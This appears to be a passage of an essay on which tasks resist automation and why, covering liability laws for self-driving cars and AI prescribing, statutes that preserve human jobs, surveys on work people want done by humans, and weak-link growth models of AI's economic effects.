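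In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never predicted that she would cross the car's path, and Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone and who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

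The driver did neglect the job, but the job was to watch a machine that rarely needed help, and Bainbridge had pointed out 35 years earlier that people do this badly. A law that puts a person in that position may add little safety while giving the company someone to blame. Remote assistants for robotaxis could face the same problem when they respond wrongly to a car's request for help.

### Insurance instead of a named person

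If a signature is meant to ensure that someone pays for harm, a company or its insurer can do that without a named person. Britain has taken this approach with self-driving cars. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates the victim when a self-driving car causes a crash, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. A 2024 law, which the government planned to bring fully into force in 2027, makes a company responsible for how the car drives and protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for its driving.

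Utah has moved in the same direction. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla's terms of service from disclaiming liability for harm from its AI's output. This places liability on Nolla, which, unlike a doctor who only signs the prescription, can fix the software.

Insuring an AI's prescription renewals can also cost less than having a physician review them. Suppose a serious prescribing mistake costs $200,000. If the AI makes one such mistake in every 100,000 renewals, covering that risk costs $2 per renewal before the insurer's expenses and profit, compared with $5 for a physician's review. The costs are equal at one mistake in 40,000 renewals. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below that, Doctronic would need 120,000 renewals without a serious mistake, nearly a hundred times the number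 of patients in its first two stages. An insurer can cover the renewals before then by charging more for the uncertainty, and lower the premium as evidence accumulates.

Some insurers may prefer not to cover AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims involving AI. A faulty update could injure thousands of patients at once, rather than only the patients of one careless doctor. Insurance also can't replace checks that prevent harm, or the threat of losing a licence, which may make a doctor more careful than a fine would make a company.

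### Fuel pumps and flight engineers

New Jersey banned drivers from pumping their own petrol in 1949, and Oregon followed in 1951, both citing safety. From 1964, equipment that let a cashier switch on a pump from inside the shop made self-service practical across the country, and by the early 1980s most American drivers filled their own tanks. Oregon kept its ban, with exceptions for rural areas, until August 2023, and New Jersey still has one. The work was never hard, and customers elsewhere did it safely for decades. For much of that time, about 4% of Americans lived in the two states. The last few percent of a task can therefore remain because of a law, even when the work is no harder than the rest.

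An Arkansas law of 1907 required many freight trains to carry a fireman, whose original job was to tend the boiler. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1968, when the trains ran on diesel. The law's defenders justified the position with a new task, arguing that a fireman was still useful as a lookout.

Aviation regulators quickly dropped a comparable requirement. From 1948, American rules required a flight engineer on airliners weighing more than 80,000 pounds. In April 1965, two months after the first flight of the DC-9, a jet designed for two pilots, the regulator replaced the weight limit with a test of the crew's workload. Older jets still needed engineers to operate an extra instrument panel. Union agreements also kept a third person in the cockpit of some airlines' Boeing 737s until a presidential task force concluded in July 1981 that a crew of two was safe.

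The aviation rule came to depend on what the crew had to do, so better equipment could satisfy it. New Jersey's law has no such test, so better fuel pumps cannot end it. Utah's pilot programmes resemble the aviation case because they tie the physician's role to measured agreement and recorded harm, although they will lapse unless legislators act on the results. A law with this kind of test will probably delay automation by years and then let it happen quickly. If the law simply names a person, it can preserve the task for generations, especially if the workers are organised and the burden on everyone else is small. Legislators may never remove some requirements, such as the need for a human judge in a criminal trial, because many people would object to a machine in that role however accurate it was.

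## Work that people want a person to do

Better machines can remove doubts about quality, but people may still want a person to do the work because they object morally to using a machine or because they value the person. A defendant who asks for a human judge may think that software would make more mistakes, or may believe that no machine should send anyone to prison even if it made none. Good evidence of accuracy would address only the first concern. In other work, the person is part of what the customer is paying for. Robots may one day play better football than people, but fans who have followed a striker since her first match would not get the same thing from watching them.

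### Which jobs Americans would keep for people

In an October 2025 working paper, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to separate doubts about AI's quality from moral objections to using it. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, they asked 2,357 American adults to rate a sample of 940 occupations, first considering AI as it is now and then imagining an AI that does the job better than people and costs less. Participants also rated how far using AI in the job would be wrong whatever its benefits.

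*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) found that the public supported automating 30% of occupations with current AI and 58% with a hypothetical AI that was better and cheaper. Another 12%, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, stayed off-limits because people found automating them morally repugnant. For the remaining 30% or so, the public neither supported automation by the superior AI nor ruled it out on principle. Some participants may not have believed such an AI was possible, and others may have been thinking of the people who would lose their jobs.

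The 12% is a share of occupations, not of tasks, hours or wages. Clergy, for example, also keep accounts and book halls, and few worshippers would mind if software did those tasks. The classification of any single occupation is also uncertain, because the 23,570 ratings average only about 25 per occupation. If each rating were a yes or no, the margin of error for one occupation would be up to 20 percentage points.

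The survey doesn't separate moral objections from the value of having a person do the work, either. Someone who finds a robot priest repugnant may think that building one is wrong, or that a blessing from a robot isn't a blessing. Pew Research Center's *Views of AI’s impact on society and human abilities* has the same ambiguity in its finding that most Americans don't want AI to advise people about their faith in God or judge whether two people could fall in love.

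Friis and Riley also found that occupations facing public resistance tend to pay more than others. Employers would save more by automating them, so they will have a stronger financial incentive to override the objections than in low-paid work. The survey respondents stated their preferences without having to pay for them.

### What people pay for human work

People often rate creative work lower when they believe a machine made it. In the experiments in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, participants judged art with an AI label to be less valuable than art with a human label, even if the AI had only helped a human artist.

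People can rate a story lower when they think an AI wrote it, yet be willing to pay just as much to read it. In an experiment with real incentives, Abel and Johnson (2025, *AI Bias for Creative Writing*) gave 654 people a short story labelled as the work of either a person or an AI. Participants assessed the story, then stated how much money they would pay, and how much work they would do, to finish reading it. The AI label lowered their assessments but made no significant difference to what they would pay, how much they would work or how long they spent reading. Yet almost 40% said afterwards that they would have paid less for an AI's story than for a person's, according to the researchers' own account, republished by Stuff.

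If readers pay the same for a person's story as for an AI's, the one that costs less to produce has the advantage. But a short story is easy to copy, and people may care more about who made an object that only they can own. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas describes an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for physical art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print by a human artist but only 21% to that of an AI-generated one. If both prints would sell for $100 when there were many copies, a single copy would sell for $144 if it were the human's and $121 if it were the AI's. The artist could then compete only if the human print cost at most $23 more to make.

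In another experiment, by Imas and Kristóf Madarász, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that some others, chosen at random, would be unable to get it. The participants were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off. This is good evidence that people value exclusivity, but weaker evidence that they value human work, since a factory can also make a limited edition. Only the experiment with prints connects exclusivity to human work.

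The same comparison between premium and cost applies to services. If an hour of counselling costs $150 with a person and $5 with an AI, a client chooses the person only if the human presence is worth at least $145 to them. If the counsellor's pay doubles, raising the price to $300, and the AI's price stays the same, the human presence has to be worth at least $295. Human services can therefore lose customers who would still choose a person if the prices were equal.

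### Companions and advisers

Therapists are on Friis and Riley's off-limits list, yet many young people already take personal problems to a chatbot. For a study published in November 2026, Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. AAPP's *Around 1 In 5 Young People Use AI Chatbots For Mental Health* reports on surveys by the research institute RAND, in which the share of adolescents and young adults who asked chatbots for advice when sad, angry or stressed rose from about 13% in early 2025 to 19% in November 2025.

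Some young people even find a chatbot easier to talk to than a professional. In an Ipsos BVA survey of 3,800 Europeans aged 11 to 25, 51% found it easy to talk to a chatbot about their mental health or private problems, compared with 37% for psychologists and 68% for friends, according to Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows*. These figures don't measure the quality of the help. A chatbot is available at midnight and costs little or nothing, while seeing a psychologist requires an appointment and a fee.

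None of these surveys shows that AI has replaced paid human work. Friends are unpaid, and many people who confide in a chatbot would never have seen a therapist. About 93% of Gallup's respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup could not tell whether loneliness led them to AI, AI made them lonelier, or something else explained both. It also could not tell whether AI companions replace human ones or add to them.

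Companionship is also a loose category. A poll by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University counted 27% of American adults as users of AI companions, but using AI for amusement was enough to qualify. Most of the young people with AI companions in Gallup's survey did not rate the relationship as high quality. In most countries a medium rating was more common than a high or low one, although almost half of Australian users gave a high rating, compared with 12% in Poland.

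The figures are still hard to reconcile with the idea that companionship can't be automated because its value lies in the person. A third of these young people have at least tried a companion that isn't a person. For some of them, the value must lie partly in having someone or something that listens, which a machine can provide. People who object to AI therapists may also be objecting to the replacement of an occupation, and could still talk to a chatbot about their own troubles.

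### How many reserved jobs would hold up wages

Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs, such as priest and judge, that society reserves for people even though machines could do them. In their model, the reserved tasks are ones that machines never do or take over late, whatever the reason for reserving them. If the volume of these tasks is "sufficient", wages can keep growing even when full automation is technically possible.

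The sufficient volume depends on how much work machines can do. Let *L* be the amount of work that all people together can do, *K* the amount that all machines can do, and *h* the fraction of tasks, by count, that society reserves for people. If people do only the reserved tasks, each of those gets *L* / *h* of work, while each of the others gets *K* / (1 − *h*). Human work is the scarcer kind if *L* / *h* is less than *K* / (1 − *h*), which means if

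*h* > *L* / (*K* + *L*).

If machines can do 19 times as much work as people, wages stay above the price of machine work only if the tasks reserved for people make up more than 5% of all work. If machines can do 99 times as much, the share must exceed 1%. Below that share, there are more people than the reserved tasks need, so some of them compete with machines, and everyone's wage falls to the price of the same work done by a machine.

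The required share shrinks as machines multiply, so the reserved set can shrink too. Korinek and Suh calculate the pace that makes wages grow fastest in the long run. If *G* is the growth rate that wages can reach at best, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, people's share of tasks should fall each year by

(1 − σ) × *G*.

With σ = 0.5 and *G* = 4%, the best pace is 2% a year, which halves the reserved share every 35 years. At 4% a year, wages stop growing because the work reserved for people shrinks as fast as capital grows.

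Friis and Riley's 12% of occupations looks like more than enough under the model, in which reserved tasks are essential to producing everything else. A court ruling may be essential to a business, but a sermon or a football match is not. When sermons or matches become expensive, people can go to fewer of them and spend the money on something else. Reserved jobs that customers can do without would therefore support wages much less than the formula implies.

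Reserving tasks for people only to protect wages also becomes very costly. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of full automation within 20 years, a government that wants the fastest wage growth starts to hold back automation in year 14. The lost output is small at first but eventually grows to almost everything the economy could have produced.

The work reserved for people may not stay reserved, either. Korinek and Suh cite two reasons from earlier work by Korinek and Megan Juelfs. If AI judges become demonstrably fairer than human ones, leaving verdicts to people who make more errors may become untenable. A robot priest could also eventually imitate a human one, including a few human imperfections, so well that worshippers couldn't tell the difference. This deception would be easier online than in a village church, where people have known the priest for years.

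### Will richer people buy more human work?

Imas expects demand for human work to grow. About 40% of American workers farmed around 1900, compared with less than 2% now. Food became cheap, but people can eat only so much, so they spent their higher incomes on other things. Imas argues that AI will likewise make most goods and many services cheap, and that spending will shift to a "relational sector". On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas defined this as goods and services that are worth more because a human took part in making or providing them.

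The argument relies on an estimate by the economists Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri that rising incomes explain more than 75% of past shifts between sectors and changes in relative prices explain the rest. Imas adds that in 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. People also judge their status by comparison with others, so the demand for exclusive things may never be satisfied.

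Imas uses Starbucks as an example of a company that automated too much. It tried to run its cafés with fewer workers and more machines, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had persuaded more customers to stay, although only the notes need a person.

A commenter below the essay, evidently the economist Philip Trammell, doubts that the spending of today's rich households shows how a richer economy will spend. Since the Dark Ages, the rich have spent a larger share of their money on human performers than the poor have. Society is now hundreds of times richer, yet performers still receive close to 0% of spending. His explanation is that people kept inventing other things to buy. A medieval lord had musicians at dinner partly because there were no recordings,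 films or holidays by plane. If AI speeds up the invention of new products, human services will face more competition for richer customers' money.

This is a serious objection, because rich people's spending today shows only what they choose from today's products. Imas answers that the relational sector is much broader than performance, and that the more relational categories already employ nearly 50 million Americans. Imas also thinks that labour's share of total income may fall while the relational sector remains a substantial part of the economy, which is a narrower claim than Trammell's question requires.

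The figure of 50 million jobs overstates how much work needs a person. These jobs make up nearly a third of American employment, but they include dishwashing, marking and filling in charts, and customers rarely care whether a person does those tasks. If a fifth of the hours in these jobs are valuable because a person does the work, those hours are about 6% of all American working hours. The one-fifth share is a guess, and no study seems to have measured it.

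### When the person is part of the task

The economist Daniel Susskind uses chess to show why people might keep doing something that machines do better. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Kasparov had wondered whether anyone would still sponsor tournaments or play once a machine was the best player. But by the end of 2022, chess was more popular than it had been for fifty years. Spectators wanted to see what a human mind could do as well as which moves were best.

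Susskind gives three reasons people may prefer human work. They may find beauty in the fact that a person made something, admire an achievement because it is hard for humans, or want someone to share their feelings. Susskind distinguishes understanding another person's emotions, which machines increasingly do, from feeling them, which would require a machine to be conscious in some sense. A dying patient may want the company of someone who feels their suffering, even if a machine could say more helpful things.

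But Susskind thinks professionals often overestimate how much their clients value personal contact. Many people gave up a friendly word from a cashier or an accountant for self-service checkouts and tax software, because they mainly wanted to pay for their shopping or file a return. Patients might likewise prefer a human doctor only until a machine's diagnoses became much better. People could even come to prefer work done by machines. Moral objections last only if they don't depend on results, and Susskind expects even those to become harder to maintain as the results improve.

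Whether such work resists automation therefore depends on whether the task itself requires a person. A machine can diagnose an illness, and a patient's preference for a doctor only delays adoption. Machines have also been winning chess games for decades, but a machine that entered a *human* chess championship would not be doing the task. More research or computing power can't change that, so the championship was never a candidate for automation. Prayer by a congregation and friendship between two people are similar, at least for those who think the person matters more than the effect.

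The last few percent of tasks can look harder to automate than they are if they include work that people want a person to do. Suppose people do 19% of tasks, as Jones and Tonetti estimated for American businesses in 2023, and that 3 of those 19 percentage points are work of this kind. If machines halve the other 16 points every ten years, people's share falls to 9.5% after 13 years and to 4.75% after another 19. It never halves again, even though machines keep taking over the other tasks at the same rate.

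## What the remaining tasks do to output and growth

If machines did 95% of all tasks at almost no cost, an economy might become four times richer or a thousand times richer, depending mainly on how much further growth required more of the other 5%. Economists call an essential task a weak link if its scarcity limits total output no matter how abundant the other tasks become. Michael Kremer's 1993 version of the idea is named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose leak destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, regardless of the quality of the other parts.

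### The weak-link formula

In Jones and Tonetti's model, an economy's output *Y* depends on the amount of each task, *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on:

*Y* ^ ((σ − 1)/σ) = α₁*Y*₁ ^ ((σ − 1)/σ) + α₂*Y*₂ ^ ((σ − 1)/σ) + …

The weights α reflect each task's importance, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is below 1, the exponents are negative, so a very abundant task adds almost nothing to the sum.

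With σ = 0.5 and two tasks, each with a weight of 1, the formula becomes 1/*Y* = 1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂. Ten units of each task then produce 5 units of output. Doubling the first task raises output to 6.7, and increasing it tenfold raises output to 9.1. However much the first task increases, output stays below 10, the amount of the other task.

The same reasoning gives the gain from automating any part of an economy. Let *s* be the share of GDP that pays for a group of tasks, and suppose machines start doing those tasks with infinite productivity. In a competitive market, the group's share of GDP equals its share of the sum on the right-hand side. As its output grows without limit, its part of the sum falls to zero, which leaves 1 − *s* of the original sum. To get back to output, one raises this to the power σ/(σ − 1). If nothing else changes, output is therefore multiplied by

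(1 / (1 − *s*)) ^ (σ/(1 − σ)).

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. With σ = 0.3, the value used in Jones and Tonetti's March 2026 draft, unlimited free software would raise GDP by 0.9%. They assume that cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer, accounts for a third of GDP. Infinite productivity in all of this work would raise GDP by about 19% (the draft gives 18%).

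Machines wouldn't need to be infinitely productive to bring most of these gains. If they only doubled the output of cognitive work, GDP would rise by 14%, and a tenfold increase would bring almost the full 19%. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of a desktop computer, which has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s. Its owner isn't 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide what to calculate and which hypothesis to test. Jones adds that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers sooner, since an attack on a single link, such as the financial system, can do great harm.

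### When machines do 95% of tasks

In a hypothetical economy, people do all the work, spread evenly over 100 equally important tasks. Machines then take over 95 of the tasks and can do an unlimited amount of each. If the displaced workers do not move to the remaining tasks, the formula with *s* = 0.95 and σ = 0.3 gives 20 ^ (0.3/0.7), so output rises 3.6-fold.

If the displaced workers all move to the last five tasks, each task has twenty times as many people and produces twenty times as much. Nothing else now limits output, so it rises by another factor of twenty, to 72 times its original level. Most of the gain from automating the 95 tasks therefore comes from moving the displaced workers to the other five.

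Machines already do much of the work, so the 72-fold gain is not a forecast. Jones and Tonetti estimated that machines did 81% of tasks in American businesses in 2023, when capital received 42% of income. In their model, raising that share of tasks to 95%, with infinitely productive machines, would increase output 2.2-fold if the displaced workers did no other work and 8.5-fold if they all moved to the remaining tasks.

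Even the 8.5-fold gain assumes that people are equally productive at every task. A programmer can't rewire a house without training, and may need a licence as well. If the last 5% of tasks require skills that few people have or can learn, the gain will be closer to the lower figure.

### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen studied why the performing arts kept getting more expensive. A string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's time, but musicians' pay has to roughly keep up with pay elsewhere, or they will take other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to goods that take less and less labour to make, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. When σ is below 1, buyers cut back too little to offset the higher price, so a growing share of spending goes to tasks whose productivity hardly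 improves.

The disease slows growth because the economy's overall productivity growth is an average across tasks, weighted by spending. Jones and Tonetti write it as

*b* + *k* × *d*,

where *b* is the improvement common to all tasks, *k* is capital's share of income and *d* is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. For American businesses since 1950, *b* is about −0.1% a year, *k* averages 0.35 and *d* is about 3.6 percentage points, which gives growth of 1.2% a year. If *k* fell towards zero, almost all of this growth would disappear, however fast the machines kept improving.

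Automation counteracts the disease by moving more tasks, and the spending on them, to machines. Jones and Tonetti estimate what would have happened if machines had kept improving at the same rate since 1950 but had taken over no more tasks. Capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing by 2023, and at least 87% of productivity growth would have been lost. Even with σ = 0.1, their most cautious assumption, the loss would have been at least 57%.

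Switching from a person to a machine brings no gain by itself in this model, because a firm switches when both cost the same. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the person would not have. Farboodi and colleagues find similar opposing forces in their model, in which machines learn from data. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the spread of automation to new tasks outweighs the Baumol effect, and capital's share rises.

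### Three endings

Jones and Tonetti extend their model into the future by adding research. Part of each year's output goes to research, which produces new ideas that improve the machines. Better machines automate more tasks and raise output, which funds more research. The outcome depends on what happens to the last few percent of tasks.

In one scenario, machines never take over some tasks, which make up 3% of all tasks in the simulations. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people seem likely to keep for at least several decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten classroom. The automated tasks become so cheap that almost all income goes to the people who do the rest. In this final stage of Baumol's cost disease, growth falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5%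 a year.

In another scenario, machines take over the last task within a finite time. They can then produce everything, including more machines, so growth no longer depends on the number of people. In the model, growth then accelerates until income becomes infinite within a finite time. No real economy could reach infinite income, so something the model leaves out, such as land or energy, would have to stop growth first.

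In the third ending, the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, as happens when task difficulty follows a Pareto distribution. The cost disease and the spread of automation roughly offset each other, and capital's share of income settles at a little over a third. Growth can level off at a high rate or explode, depending on the model's other parameters.

### Two speeds

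Jones and Tonetti simulate all three endings at two speeds. In the slow version, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in American business as a whole. Growth in income per person rises from about 2% a year now to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060 incomes are 13% higher than under constant growth.

In this version, the three endings look the same for about 75 years. At the measured pace of 1.7% a year, people's share of tasks would take more than a century to fall from 19% to 3%. It falls somewhat faster in the simulation because automation speeds up, but still takes decades to get near the point where the endings differ. So even with perfect growth statistics for the next several decades, we would learn almost nothing about whether machines can do the last 3% of tasks.

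In the fast version of the simulation, all machines improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, the gap Jones and Tonetti estimate for computer manufacturing. Growth exceeds 6% in 2030 and approaches 10% in 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. This is more a thought experiment than a forecast, because the simulated economy was already growing by 4.2% a year at the start, about twice the actual rate. Even with that faster start, income takes about 40 years to become infinite.

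| | Slow version | Fast version |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in yearly improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |
| If machines take over every task | Explosion in the distant future | Infinite income before 2060 |
| If people keep 3% of tasks | Growth eventually falls to 0.5% | Growth eventually falls to 0.5% |

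The slow start has been more consistent from draft to draft than any particular figure. In January 2026 Jones and Tonetti put the income gain by 2060 at 19% in their main simulation, compared with 13% in the slow version in March. In slides for a talk in May, Jones put the gain at 15% and raised growth in 2040 in the fast version from 9.6% to 13%. Jones and Tonetti released a further version in November.

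Jones thinks the real future probably lies between continuity and a dramatic acceleration. In the essay published in summer 2026, Jones writes that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. (Jones took leave from Stanford to become a paid employee of Anthropic on June 30, 2026. The company made contact after the essay was finished and in proof.)

### How low is σ?

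The next table shows the formula's results for different values of σ. The columns for 95% of tasks start from an economy where people do everything.

| σ | Software (2% of GDP) | Cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 95% of tasks, displaced workers idle | 95% of tasks, displaced workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.5% | +11% | × 2.1 | × 42 |
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% | × 3.6 | × 72 |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% | × 20 | × 400 |
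| 0.7 | +5% | +158% | × 1,100 | × 22,000 |

Unlimited software makes little difference at any of these values of σ. But if displaced workers stay idle, the gain from automating 95% of tasks is about 300 times larger when σ is 0.7 than when it is 0.3. Predicting how much the last 5% will limit output therefore requires a good estimate of σ.

Nobody has measured σ directly, so Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. A 2022 review by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues argued for an average of 0.3, while Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated 0.5 to 0.7 in 2021. These figures should be upper limits on σ, because they also include firms giving machines new tasks, while σ measures only how easily firms can use more of the tasks that machines already do. An upper limit of 0.7 is consistent with almost every row of the table.

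Computers provide a more direct test. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, and computers have taken over many new tasks, which should have raised their share of income. But that share fell from 4.3% of American business output around 2000 to 3.0% in recent years. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, which is good evidence that σ is below 1 but not that it is as low as 0.3.

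All of this evidence comes from limited changes, while the formula extrapolates to infinite abundance. When a task becomes a thousand times cheaper, firms may find ways of working that nobody would have considered at the old price. Jones and Tonetti allow for new methods of doing a task, but they keep the list of tasks fixed. In practice, firms can also drop tasks. For example, if AI lets one employee do work that used to take two, the handoff between them disappears, which removes a weak link without automating it.

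Demirer and colleagues expect the arrangement of tasks to matter more as AI becomes reliable enough to do longer chains of them. They also show that firms' choices about arranging work can add up to an economy-wide formula of the kind Jones and Tonetti use. This makes the formula more credible, but σ could still change as firms reorganise. If firms learn to work around scarce tasks, σ will be higher over twenty years than over two. However, firms have had half a century to reorganise around computers, and computers' share of income has still fallen since 2000.

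Jones has since moved to a lower value of σ. In a later essay, Jones calculates that GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced half of all economic inputs, according to Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), written by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay. The formula gives that result with σ = 0.2, whereas σ = 0.3 would give a gain of 35%.

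The value of σ also decides whether growth explodes in the third ending. Jones and Tonetti measure how strongly growth feeds on itself with a number Φ, which is approximately

(*p* + *x* / (1 − σ)) / *g*.

Here *p* is the rate at which people improve at their tasks, *x* is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and *g* is the initial growth rate of GDP. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If Φ is below 1, growth in income per person settles at *n*Φ / (1 − Φ), where *n* is population growth.

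Φ is about 2 in the fast version and 0.95 in the slow version. The slow version is close enough to the threshold for explosive growth that small changes in σ have large effects. With population growth of 1% a year, its long-run growth is 19% a year. Lowering σ alone to 0.2 reduces Φ to about 0.88 and long-run growth to 7%, while raising it to 0.5 increases Φ to 1.3 and makes growth explosive. The slow start is fairly robust, but the long-run results depend on σ, which nobody knows precisely enough.

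### Will AI follow past trends?

Many people who expect rapid progress in AI still expect weak links to hold back growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call themselves "extremely bullish" on AI but consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will progress.

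History supports more than one view of how AI will affect growth. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and neither electricity nor the internet changed that rate for long, so AI may not change it either. Growth might also have slowed without those inventions, in which case AI may keep it at 2%. But growth has not been steady over a longer period. Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that it accelerated with the Industrial Revolution.

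Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts Jones and Tonetti's model as an account of past growth but doubts that it captures what is new about AI. Coey suggests, among other things, adding "digital workers", whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce. In Jones and Tonetti's model, however, an AI system that can do a task as cheaply as a person has automated it. If digital workers can do every task, no tasks are left to automate, but if they can't do the last 5%, adding more of them doesn't lift the limit those tasks set on output.

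Coey also points out that new ideas in the model improve machines at every task in the same proportion, while real inventors would concentrate on the bottlenecks. The measured rates of automation already include the results of such efforts. Growers have long had good reason to want a strawberry-picking machine, for example, and people still pick nearly all fresh strawberries. But the incentive to automate strengthens as fewer tasks remain, because more and more spending goes to them, so past rates may underestimate how fast the last tasks will be automated.

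A third objection is that Jones and Tonetti leave out tasks that people and machines do together. They assume that either a person or a machine does each task, so better machines never make people better at the tasks they keep. But an AI system that helps an electrician find a fault makes the electrician better at the job. This matters if some tasks are never automated, because growth then eventually falls to the rate at which people improve. If AI tools raised that rate from the assumed 0.5% a year to 2%, growth would end up at today's rate.

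Coey also has doubts about how the model treats research. It has no separate process by which AI improves AI, and it holds the productivity of research effort fixed, although AI may help scientists choose better experiments. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions another recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's fast version has the same property, so faster research would change the timing more than the logic. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

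The blog Bayesian Investor makes a more radical objection, that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. The blogger expects robots to match a typical worker around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The blogger also thinks Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, largely miss a break in the trend that began about a decade ago, when AI systems started to learn skills that carry over from one task to another.

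The blogger may be right about the break, because human labour no longer limits output if machines can do everything. But the date is ambitious. Even if robot production doubled every year, building enough robots to do all of America's physical work would take five to seven years, so capable robots that arrived in 2030 would not replace most physical labour until about the mid-2030s.

The formula also applies to scarce inputs other than labour. Suppose land, energy and minerals receive 10% of income and their supply can't grow. With σ = 0.3 and an unlimited supply of everything else, output could rise only 2.7-fold, and an economy growing by 30% a year would reach that limit in under four years. Energy supply can grow, but the economy's growth would then depend on how fast people or robots could build power plants. The blogger expects limits of this kind after 2030, so the disagreement is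 partly about how tight they will be.

Bayesian Investor adds that industry can expand without the tasks that resist automation, which might include dementia care or professional sport. That is plausible, and it would mean that these tasks needn't limit factory output. They could still limit GDP growth, which weights each product by how much people spend on it. If people spend most of their money on care because goods have become almost free, measured growth will be close to the growth in care, however fast factories expand.

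## What happens to the pay of people who do the remaining tasks

If most spending ends up on the tasks that machines can't do, the people who do those tasks might expect to earn a great deal. Amodei was similarly optimistic in May 2026, when he said that once AI does 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%. He expected that 10% to grow until it filled the working day, with each worker producing far more than before. Gans replied that lawyers might instead have less legal work, and that firms would then need fewer of them.

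Suppose a legal case takes 100 hours of a lawyer's time and AI does 90 of them. Each lawyer can then handle ten times as many cases. If labour is the only cost, the price of a case falls to a tenth, and the number of lawyers depends on how many more cases clients bring at that price. Let ε be the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. The number of lawyers changes by a factor of 10^(ε − 1). With ε = 0.5, about two-thirds of the lawyers lose their jobs, and with ε = 1.5 their number triples.

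This calculation assumes that lawyers use the time they save to take on more cases. They could also use it to do each case better.

### More time for fewer tasks

In Kremer's O-ring model, output is the product of the quality of every task, so one badly done task spoils the rest. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this to a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among *n* tasks. The quality of each task is proportional to the time the worker spends on it. When machines take over *k* tasks, the worker has more time for the others. If *q* is the machines' quality, measured against the worker's quality before automation, output is multiplied by

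*q*^*k* × (*n* / (*n* − *k*))^(*n* − *k*).

Suppose a worker spends 40 hours a week on five tasks, eight hours on each. The third column of the table assumes that machines do the automated tasks exactly as well as the worker did. The last column gives the minimum machine quality at which automating one more task does not reduce output.

| Tasks automated | Hours per remaining task | Output | Machine quality needed for the next task |
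|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.4 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 4.6 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 20 | 6.3 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | None | 1 | None |

The first machine can raise output even if it is less than half as good as the worker. The last one has to be five times as good, because by then the worker spends the whole week on the one remaining task. The fifth task is therefore much harder to automate profitably than the first, even though all five started out equally difficult.

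But automating the last task also saves the worker's entire wage. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas gives the example of a system that costs $10 million. If it automates one of a worker's 20 tasks, the firm still needs the worker, but if it automates the only remaining task, the firm saves the whole salary. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who combine seven or eight different tasks.

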